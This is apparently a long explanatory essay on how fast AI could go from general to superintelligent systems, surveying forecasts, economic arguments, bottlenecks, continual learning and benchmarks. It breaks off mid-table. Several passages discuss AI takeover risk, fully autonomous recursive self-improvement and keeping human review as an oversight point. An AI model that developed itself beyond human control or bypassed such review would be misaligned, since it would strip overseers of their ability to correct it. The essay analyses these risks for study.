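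Finally, Yudkowsky objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from doubling the world economy until a superintelligence could ignore them, so growth might stay near 5% a year until the catastrophe. Davidson agrees that output is a lagging indicator, and distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its effects spread. Christiano replied that if people refused to use AI to speed up research and then changed their minds, a sudden takeoff would be very likely. The test therefore depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on how fast AI improves.

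### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano now thinks the change could come very soon. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. By superintelligence he means systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

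Christiano expects rapid progress because AI companies are automating more of their own research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour that goes into it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world a decade earlier. The term "slow" referred to the stages before superintelligence and did not imply that they would take long. Christiano also sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth, meaning that institutions would struggle to manage it.

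The forecast still fits badly with Christiano's 2018 test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Output has not grown at anything like the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and the first one-year doubling follows soon afterwards, takeoff will count as fast. It could still count as slow if factories, power plants and laws held growth back for several years after superintelligence. Otherwise Yudkowsky will have been right that AI could become enormously powerful before it transformed the economy, even if its abilities improved without a jump.

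Other forecasters brought their dates forward that month after an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that some may be overreacting, and puts the chance of AI that can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He points out that when progress is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it is accelerating can shift the predicted date a lot.

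Christiano's main example is mathematics. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he argued that AI had brought more advances in the field in October than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. Machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, he said, but companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it.

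Progress in mathematics partly supports both sides of the older debate. Models had been getting better at it for years, as Christiano would expect, but many new results came in a short time once the models were good enough to do research. Other fields may reach that point at different times. Genewein and colleagues suggest that society may face a series of large changes, none of which marks the arrival of superintelligence. Steady improvement could produce such a series if programming, medicine and engineering each require a different level of ability before AI can do most of the work.

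## The case that hard problems hold gains back

People who expect a long takeoff mostly agree that AI is improving quickly. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine minds could one day make the world economy double in months or even weeks. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, doubts that a sudden intelligence explosion is near but still expects explosive economic growth. They and others doubt that better software alone will soon take AI from human level to far beyond it. Their reasons differ, and one could be wrong without weakening the others.

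### Intelligence as many skills

Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this on a shared blog in 2008. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 (mentioned in Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*). Hanson held that "intelligence" is a name for a large collection of abilities. He compared hoping for one master insight into intelligence to hoping for a grand theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once. Cars, crops and hospitals get better through thousands of separate discoveries, and he expected minds to improve the same way. He also thought that a mind's power comes mostly from accumulated detailed knowledge and much less from its basic design, so a small team with a clever new design would still lack most of what makes a mind useful.

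François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised for some environment. He also argued that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's language, books, tools and institutions, which enlarging a single brain would not change. His other example was science, which already improves itself because each discovery helps with later ones. Its resources have grown exponentially, but he judged its progress to be roughly linear.

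Recent AI progress partly supports Hanson's view. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes, and less from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. However, the same design and broadly the same training methods have raised performance in programming, translation and mathematics together, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly piecemeal view.

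How far skills carry over from one field to another is disputed. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, argues that AI companies improve at what they aim for, often by paying for training data that looks almost identical to a popular test. Generalisation does happen, but it is messy. For example, training the language model Tülu 3 on a small set of synthetic instruction-following exercises also improved its mathematics. The post treats this as a lucky find, though a company that runs more experiments will also make more such finds.

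The same post's objection that models had made no discoveries, despite having absorbed so much human knowledge, is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list several discoveries by AI, including the Navier–Stokes proof and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

The many-skills view counts most against Byrnes, whose argument requires intelligence to have a simple core. It counts less against *AI 2027*, because if progress requires ten thousand small discoveries, hundreds of thousands of automated researchers can look for them in parallel. Such a workforce would also resemble a civilisation more than a single large brain, which weakens Chollet's first argument. His observation about science still applies, because a larger workforce may only keep pace with harder problems.

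### Thorstad's doubt about sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim's defenders, Chalmers and Bostrom in particular, have given too little support for the growth it assumes. This doubt applies to the third premise of Chalmers's argument, the step from AI+ to AI++, and to the proportionality thesis that supports it. Someone can accept that AI will surpass every person and still deny that each gain will bring an equally large one for dozens of generations.

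Bostrom's version shows how much depends on the growth assumption. According to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, Bostrom draws on Moore's law and advances in software to suggest that intelligence doubles every 18 months. If human effort is constant, this means that recalcitrance, the effort each further gain takes, falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Now suppose that the system takes over the work, so that the effort also rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*:

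rate of improvement = *k* × *I* × *I* = *k* × *I*<sup>2</sup>

With *k* set to match the 18-month doubling, the next doubling takes 13 months, the one after that 6.5, the third 3.25, and so on. In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, the doubling times add up to 26 months, at which point the formula gives infinite intelligence.

Thorstad replies that fifty years of hardware improvements have brought diminishing returns in intelligence, which suggests that further gains have been getting harder. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption". They add that in finite natural systems, friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity.

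Those who expect a rapid rise answer that progress can speed up even while each step gets harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more work than the last, but also doubles the number of automated researchers the same chips can run. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the last, it would take one and a half times as long. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents empirical evidence that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

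Thorstad's argument is also weaker against a short takeoff than against an open-ended explosion. AI capabilities might accelerate for two years and then level off, growing by much less than the "orders of magnitude" in the hypothesis he disputes, and still surpass those of every large team of human experts.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, approach the question through the history of technology. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so they are not predicting a small effect. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

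Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework applies unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, though he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The framework therefore can't settle how long takeoff will last, because it doesn't apply to a fast takeoff.

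Narayanan addressed that exception more directly in September 2026, after Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a chart of how far it had automated its own work. In a short online note, Narayanan separated six things that people tend to run together:

1. Task delegation: people hand pieces of work to AI.
2. Task automation: AI completes those pieces without help.
3. Process automation: AI also handles everything that connects them.
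4. Faster progress: the field as a whole advances more quickly.
5. Recursive self-improvement: AI develops its own successors.
6. Intelligence explosion: the successors improve at an accelerating rate.

**From delegation to task automation.** Delegation is well advanced. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. But Narayanan reads the top level on an Anthropic chart as full autonomy on a task, and that level was still at 0%.

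**From tasks to the whole process.** Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. The company called it a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only one part of it speeds up. If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project runs only 2.5 times as fast, because the remaining 40% still has to happen.

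However, AI may learn to review code too. The human bottleneck will last only if the connecting work resists automation or if people choose to keep it. Narayanan wants people to keep it because it gives them points at which to oversee the process. He welcomes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. But a bottleneck that companies keep for safety is a deliberate slowdown, and a less cautious competitor could remove it.

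Narayanan's main precedent for automation bringing only modest gains is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and he finds it unclear whether users are better off. He also points to a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if researchers all consult similar models and end up with similar ideas.

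Some evidence suggests that AI research is doing better than this. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Interconnects also emphasises that companies train towards benchmarks, which makes them an imperfect measure of progress.

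**From faster progress to self-improvement.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. The Interconnects post argues that language models are unlikely to get there soon, because AI research involves exploring data and launching expensive training runs on a hunch.

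A commenter who thinks an explosion is likely replied with the reasoning behind *AI 2027*. In that reasoning, AI that fully automated coding would make research about five times as fast. People working without AI would then need roughly five more years to build AI that could do all AI research, including the messy parts. At five times the speed, that work would take one year, or less if AI kept improving. The commenter thought a threefold speed-up more likely, which would mean 20 months. But if the unassisted work would take 20 years, it would still take almost seven with a threefold speed-up. The two sides therefore disagree about how much AI would speed up research and how long the unassisted work would take, and nobody has measured either well.

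Even AI that improved itself might not set off explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines the limit on how much research can be divided among many workers, and how quickly better technology raises it. If the limit rises as fast as the research effort, the usual explosion follows. If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing an explosion.

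Narayanan is right that each step needs its own evidence. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five happening would be only 33%. But the steps are not independent, because AI good enough to replace human reviewers would probably help with the later steps too. Separating the steps also doesn't show that they will take long.

### Erdil's complementary advances

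Erdil's reasons are more economic. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes happening at the same time in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Besiroglu expects very capable AI to likewise be one of many changes happening together.

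The two of them think that jobs require more abilities than outsiders assume. Booking flights is a small part of what a travel agent does, so AI that can book a flight has not automated the job. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one major ability about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in training compute. It learned first to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason abstractly and write code. He thought training compute could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres, chip factories and power supplies took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, AI would gain one more major ability from that growth, but it might still lack several, such as coherence over long projects and a full grasp of images and sound. This estimate leaves out future gains in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, those gains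 alone would match a thousandfold increase in compute in a little over six years.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives three reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion:

- A researcher's job is messy, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general.
- Progress needs computing power for experiments and real-world data as well as thinking, so a huge increase in thinking alone would run into shortages of the others.
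- Many important software advances work only at large scale, so software may not keep improving at its current rate once compute stops growing.

He called these arguments "not very strong" and still gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

He also expects the first AI workers to be expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but in 2025 they were only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. Extending that pattern, Erdil guessed that automating all remote work would initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it. He put a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 at 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>:

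4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 4,000,000 brains

This is a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, so it supports his view that automating the whole economy will take a long time. It is less reassuring about AI research, where the leading companies employ only thousands of people, so even a small part of that capacity would outnumber them.

Erdil debated Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, on 27 November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. During the debate, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at "maybe" 10–20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated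 in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear quickly after that.

Erdil has moved some way towards the faster view. In April 2025 he expected AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045, and he gave a software explosion about a 10% chance over a decade. He also said that AI seemed very far from being able to pick up and play an arbitrary video game from the online shop Steam. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI finished an unfamiliar one. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI has evidently been gaining missing abilities faster than he expected.

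Some people who expect a fast takeoff accept much of his description of current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result.

Erdil's case is mostly about when takeoff will begin. He thinks rapid growth in AI capabilities needs more chips and data, which a fast-growing economy could supply once AI had automated much of it. On this view AGI arrives late, but capabilities could still rise quickly afterward.

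### A speedboat on the Pacific

Steve Newman argues that AI is progressing quickly but still has far to go. *AI is Racing Forward*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. People who see the boat's speed assume it is crossing a lake, while people who think the far shore is distant assume it must be a rowing boat.

Newman argues that people misjudge how far AI still has to go because they test it on tasks that are easy to evaluate, such as passing the bar exam, and overlook tasks it can't yet attempt, such as practising law. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or wrestled, but until someone notices this, it seems about to win everything. Its designers may not know what skills it lacks until it tries the events that need them.

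He wrote this before OpenAI had fully released o1, an early reasoning model, and his examples are dated. They included managing a class of eight-year-olds, troubleshooting an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel. One reader objected that several of these tests measure access to information more than ability. An AI system with a team's emails and messages might diagnose the team's problems quite well.

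The ocean comparison also gives no way to measure how much work remains. If every new achievement only reveals more problems, no amount of progress could count against the comparison. Newman also claims that AI would need several more breakthroughs by people before it could lead its own development. This is easier to test, because it would be false if AI began to make such breakthroughs itself.

### Seven bottlenecks and what might relieve them

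Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between AGI and superintelligence, each with forces that could counter it. They leave open whether any obstacle would stop progress for years or only slow it.

| Bottleneck | Possible counter-force |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data runs short | Synthetic data, simulations and data from AI's own activity; methods that learn from less |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Earnings from AI, greater efficiency and large-scale construction |
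| Large pretrained neural networks prove insufficient | Research into new approaches, with help from AI that falls short of AGI |
| Research gets harder | AI that chooses better hypotheses, needs fewer experiments and costs less to run |
| AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Large groups of AI systems, or a shift to learning through interaction |
| Nobody can evaluate general ability beyond human level | AI that writes evaluations and helps people give feedback |
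| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Economic and political pressure, and competition between countries |

They think harder research problems may slow progress only slightly, because a company can add automated researchers far faster than a university can train people. They take evaluation more seriously, as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

Many of the ways to ease these bottlenecks depend on AI that is already good at research, so the bottlenecks could ease together once such AI exists. These methods also compete for computing power. A company that uses its chips to generate synthetic data has fewer left to run automated researchers, and those researchers need some of the same chips for their experiments.

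## Is the first general system proficient from the start?

The first AGI might be good at most jobs as soon as its developers switch it on, or it might be a fast learner that has not yet learned any of them. The difference affects when takeoff begins. The median person can't draft a contract or design a bridge, but many people could learn to do either. A machine with an ordinary person's ability to learn, but no education, would not count as AGI under a definition based on what it can already do. If the definition were based on what it could learn, the machine would count immediately, and takeoff would include the time it then spent in training.

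### Capacity and acquired skill

In his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing separated the capacity to learn from the skills learned. Programming an adult mind directly looked like an enormous job, so he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. Under this plan, the first machine with a human capacity to learn would start with almost no human skills. Turing hoped that a child's brain has so little mechanism that something similar would be fairly easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

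François Chollet made the distinction more exact in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, a high score on a task is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can raise the score by adding training data. Similarly, if two students get the same mark but one studied for a week and the other for a year, the mark alone doesn't show who learns faster.

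*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, says that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. If the cars' total was two million hours, they had at least 20,000 times as much practice. Under Chollet's definition, this comparison overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because by the age of sixteen the teenager has spent more than 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. If all of that counts as experience, the ratio falls to about twenty. The teenager also has a brain that evolution shaped for seeing and moving.

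Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction at the theoretical limit of intelligence. Their ideal agent, AIXI, treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It updates the weights as evidence comes in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible, averaged over all those environments. No real computer can run AIXI, but even this agent starts out ignorant and has to explore, so it would probably do worse than an ordinary chatbot on its first day as a bookkeeper.

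They therefore warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the model's network design and training algorithm together, and scored on average performance over a whole lifetime. Anyone comparing it with a trained model should first give AIXI the same training data.

The choice of score can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system gets 70% of a new job right from the first day and never improves. Another gets 20% right at first, then gains five percentage points a week until it reaches 95%. The second system matches the first after 10 weeks, but its average since the start takes 22.5 weeks to catch up. A company that tested both on the first day would choose the first system, even though the second would get more of the job right over a year.

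### Starting ignorant or starting educated

A machine that learns from experience, like Turing's child, might still grow up quickly. Suppose that it needs as much experience as a 20-year-old person and can take it in at 100 times human speed:

(20 × 365 days) ÷ 100 = 73 days

This works only if the world it learns from also runs 100 times as fast. A simulated office or a mathematics course could run that fast, but patients, factories and classrooms can't. If just two of the 20 years have to be practice in the physical world, the education takes two years and about two months. Many copies could practise side by side, which would help with a skill like driving. It would help much less when the system has to wait for a result, such as whether last year's pupils still remember their fractions.

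By contrast, a system trained on human text has some information about nearly every occupation before it is put to work in any of them. The essay on Second Thoughts puts the training data of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read ten trillion tokens.

It is less certain whether this knowledge amounts to proficiency. Second Thoughts borrows psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is what a mind has learned, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something new. Models seem superhuman in crystallised intelligence, and this may hide weakness in fluid intelligence. In support, the essay notes that GPT-4, a model from 2023, remembers far more facts than a person does, even though the best public estimate gives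 it 1.8 trillion adjustable connections and the human brain has perhaps 100 trillion. This may be because models store facts in a shallower, more compact form that is harder to apply in new situations. That explanation is a guess, and AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 count against a strong version of it.

Today's systems don't fit neatly into either category. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, but then have it practise on large numbers of artificial tasks and reinforce what works. Genewein and colleagues report that this later training has begun to use as much computing power as the text stage, or more. The first AGI will therefore probably start with both extensive knowledge and a good deal of practice, though only at tasks its developers could turn into exercises.

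### Learning on the job

Developers normally freeze a language model before release, so using it doesn't change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe of frozen models with tools, retrieval and extra reasoning time won't reach AGI. They list continual learning, the ability to keep gaining skill from experience without losing older skills, among the missing ingredients. According to Second Thoughts, Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 that AGI would arrive when models could learn continually.

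On the first day of a job, a capable person with the right degree still doesn't know where the files are, whom to ask or which written rules everyone ignores. Within a few months, they know these things without having to think. Second Thoughts argues that frozen models do all their work "in their first hour on the job", however well they were trained.

Models do have substitutes for continual learning. A developer can put instructions, earlier conversations and the model's own notes into its context window (the text it can consult while working), or let it search a store of documents. Genewein and colleagues call useful material in the context "a very potent way" to raise a model's general abilities. They note that some people count this as continual learning in a wide sense, since a tool or a set of notes saves the next instance from working everything out again.

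The essay on Second Thoughts expresses doubt that the substitutes can support large projects. Longer contexts are expensive, and people manage their memories far more flexibly, setting a matter aside for weeks and returning to it when they need it. Splitting a project among several AI agents has a drawback too. A programmer who finishes one piece of a large system understands the rest slightly better and may have found a handy way to test it. Twenty such hints may eventually lead to a different design. If a separate agent does each piece and then discards its memory, no agent accumulates the hints.

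This objection is stronger for some kinds of learning than for others. A model can learn from good notes where a company keeps its contracts and how the finance director likes a table laid out. It's less clear that a model can learn a craft this way, since written instructions aren't enough for a person to learn the violin.

Developers could instead train models on long projects before release, but a model would learn little from each project if it were told only whether it succeeded. Second Thoughts estimates that a model learns roughly one bit of information from each practice task, because the only feedback is that it passed or failed. A copy that works nonstop on one-minute tasks collects about 43,000 bits in a month, while a copy that works on a month-long project collects one. A developer could make up the difference by running 43,000 projects in parallel, at great expense, or by finding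 a way for the model to learn more from each. Intermediate feedback would also help. Software projects offer plenty of it, because a model can check at many points whether its program runs, but a management consultant may wait a year to find out whether the advice was any good.

### What copying can spread

Developers can copy a trained system along with its experience, so only one instance would have to learn each job. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could also train a specialist by replaying many lifetimes of recorded experience, then run as many copies as they needed and halt them afterwards without losing anything.

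If the first AGI could learn on the job about as well as a person, copying it would considerably shorten the apprentice stage of takeoff. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations, and an instance takes a year to learn each one. A single instance would need 1,000 years to learn them all, but 1,000 instances working in parallel would finish in a year. The stage would last as long as the slowest apprenticeship, regardless of the number of occupations. The instances would still need to find employers willing to take on novices.

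The result would be 1,000 specialists, though, and combining what they had learned into one system is harder than copying any of them. The essay on Second Thoughts points out that an instance that spent a year as an accountant will have changed its network in a different direction from one that spent the year as a therapist. Merging the two might produce a system that is good at neither job. Developers can already train one model across several data centres, but only in limited ways and with close coordination between the sites. The accountant instance will also have learned a lot about particular clients, and the developer would have to keep that information out of any shared model.

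A more cautious method is to collect records of the work, remove the private details and train the next general model on the rest. This takes longer than merging, and records can be a poor substitute for practice. Merging is often unnecessary, because the accountant can ask the therapist. A single general mind would do better mainly where a problem draws on both fields and neither specialist notices that it does.

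### If one insight is missing

Current models already have enormous knowledge, fast reading and a large working memory. Some AI safety writers infer that if only one insight is missing, AGI would arrive abruptly. For example, if models lacked only continual learning and a researcher discovered how to add it to an existing one, the resulting system would combine a person's ability to learn with the strengths machines already had, rather than starting as a child in Turing's sense. It might therefore be far above human level within days of first reaching it.

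If no insight is missing, the same writers instead expect larger models and more training to take AI from intern to junior programmer to senior researcher, perhaps within months, with each generation only somewhat better than the last. The longer a missing insight takes to find, the more extreme the first scenario becomes, because each year of ordinary progress adds to the strengths that the insight would complete.

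Byrnes also predicts a jump, but expects a new kind of algorithm to replace language models, and such a system would have to acquire its own knowledge. The missing-insight argument works only if the insight can be added to existing models. If the insight required a completely different network, the new system could still read the same text and use older models as tools, but it would not start with their abilities.

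Critics reply that a weaker version would come first, much as Christiano argued about AI in general. An early system with continual learning might forget half of what it learned. Reasoning models developed in roughly this way. OpenAI had a prototype in 2023, well before it released o1, and later models gradually got better at reasoning. Genewein and colleagues likewise classify continual learning as an evolution of current methods, with a large research community already working on it.

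The main dispute is over the size of the missing piece, and the human genome gives each side some support. Byrnes takes the genome's small size as evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple. Second Thoughts concludes from the same few billion bits that the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of choices, most of them rigorously tested by evolution, which would make present AI designs very crude. If so, many small improvements to learning remain to be found, and they are unlikely to come all at once. But a few of those choices could account for most of the benefit to general intelligence, and finding the last of those few might still produce a large jump.

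### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of how well AI does unfamiliar professional work. In it, AI agents attempted 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each consisted of the brief, any files the freelancer had started with and the finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all the projects together had taken more than 6,000 hours.

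Three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept each AI submission as at least as good as the freelancer's. Detailed marking schemes had proved inadequate because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

The best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025. Those projects were mostly small, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Judges found poor quality in about 46% of the submissions and missing pieces in 36%, and nearly 18% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at sound editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts. Many attempts failed because the agent could not check its own work, especially when checking meant looking around a building in three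 dimensions or playing a game.

A year later the results were very different. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

These figures are evidence that the first AGI will start with considerable professional skill. The projects were judged against the work of experienced freelancers, and those whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The median person would probably complete very few of the same 240 projects without training. Fable 5.2 does a large share of them at a professional standard, while people still disagree about whether AGI exists. It falls short of that standard on the other 59%, so the first AGI may be expert in some trades but not good enough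 to be hired in others.

The index barely tests learning on the job. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief contained everything needed to finish the project, so agents didn't have to learn over time what a client wanted. They also excluded work that involves clients or colleagues, such as tutoring and project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Inexperience should be the greatest handicap in those jobs. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% also came from developers releasing better models, so it shows how fast the industry can add skills but doesn't show how fast any one model could add them for itself.

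### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A worker also has to be dependable, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in this respect in even the best models. It contains 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

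The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and across the variations in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further, and one scored only 18.6%. The top five solved every family when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably.

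Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a worker gets each one right 97% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is only 22%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 95%. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and correct some of them. An AI agent that checks its work can do the same, provided it can detect its errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text. A model that misreads a picture may misread it again when it checks.

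The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a fair sample of everyday work. Each question is also a single exchange without tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would catch a mistake during a longer job. Still, the results make it doubtful that the first AGI will be uniformly competent, because a system could reach the median on most cognitive tasks and still miscount objects more often than a child would.

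### A test of learning

Settling the matter would require following a system over time, which neither benchmark does. A better test would place AI systems in jobs that their developers had not prepared them for and measure their work on the first day, after a week and after several months. Human beginners would do the same jobs with the same help. Half of the AI systems would have their memories erased every evening, so that researchers could distinguish what the others had learned from what they already knew. They could then copy the best learner and see whether the copies did equally well for a new employer.

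A high score on the first day would mean that AGI needed little training on the job. A low score that rose quickly would suggest that it had to learn first, like Turing's child. Researchers could then use the rate of improvement and the test on the copies to estimate roughly how long that stage of takeoff might last.

Repeating the test on each new generation of models would also help test the missing-insight argument. If the systems learned a little faster each year, continual learning would be arriving gradually, as the critics expect. If first-day scores kept rising but each generation still learned little on the job, the models would be gaining other strengths while the insight was still missing.

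## Does AI research repay its own rising cost?

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because people make the easiest discoveries first. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the mid-2010s, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

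The 18-fold rise in chip research effort is compatible with an intelligence explosion. It amounts to a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If denser chips had immediately supplied more chip researchers, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. For AI software, an explosion therefore depends on whether the software improves faster than further improvements get harder.

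### When each doubling pays for the next

The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *E* the total effort so far, both set to 1 at the start:

*S* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>

To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new work as the one before. But software that is twice as efficient also runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

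2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

If *r* is exactly 1, this factor is 1 and progress continues at a steady pace. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and below 1 it is slower. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes four months:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 8 months | 19 months | 8.2 years |
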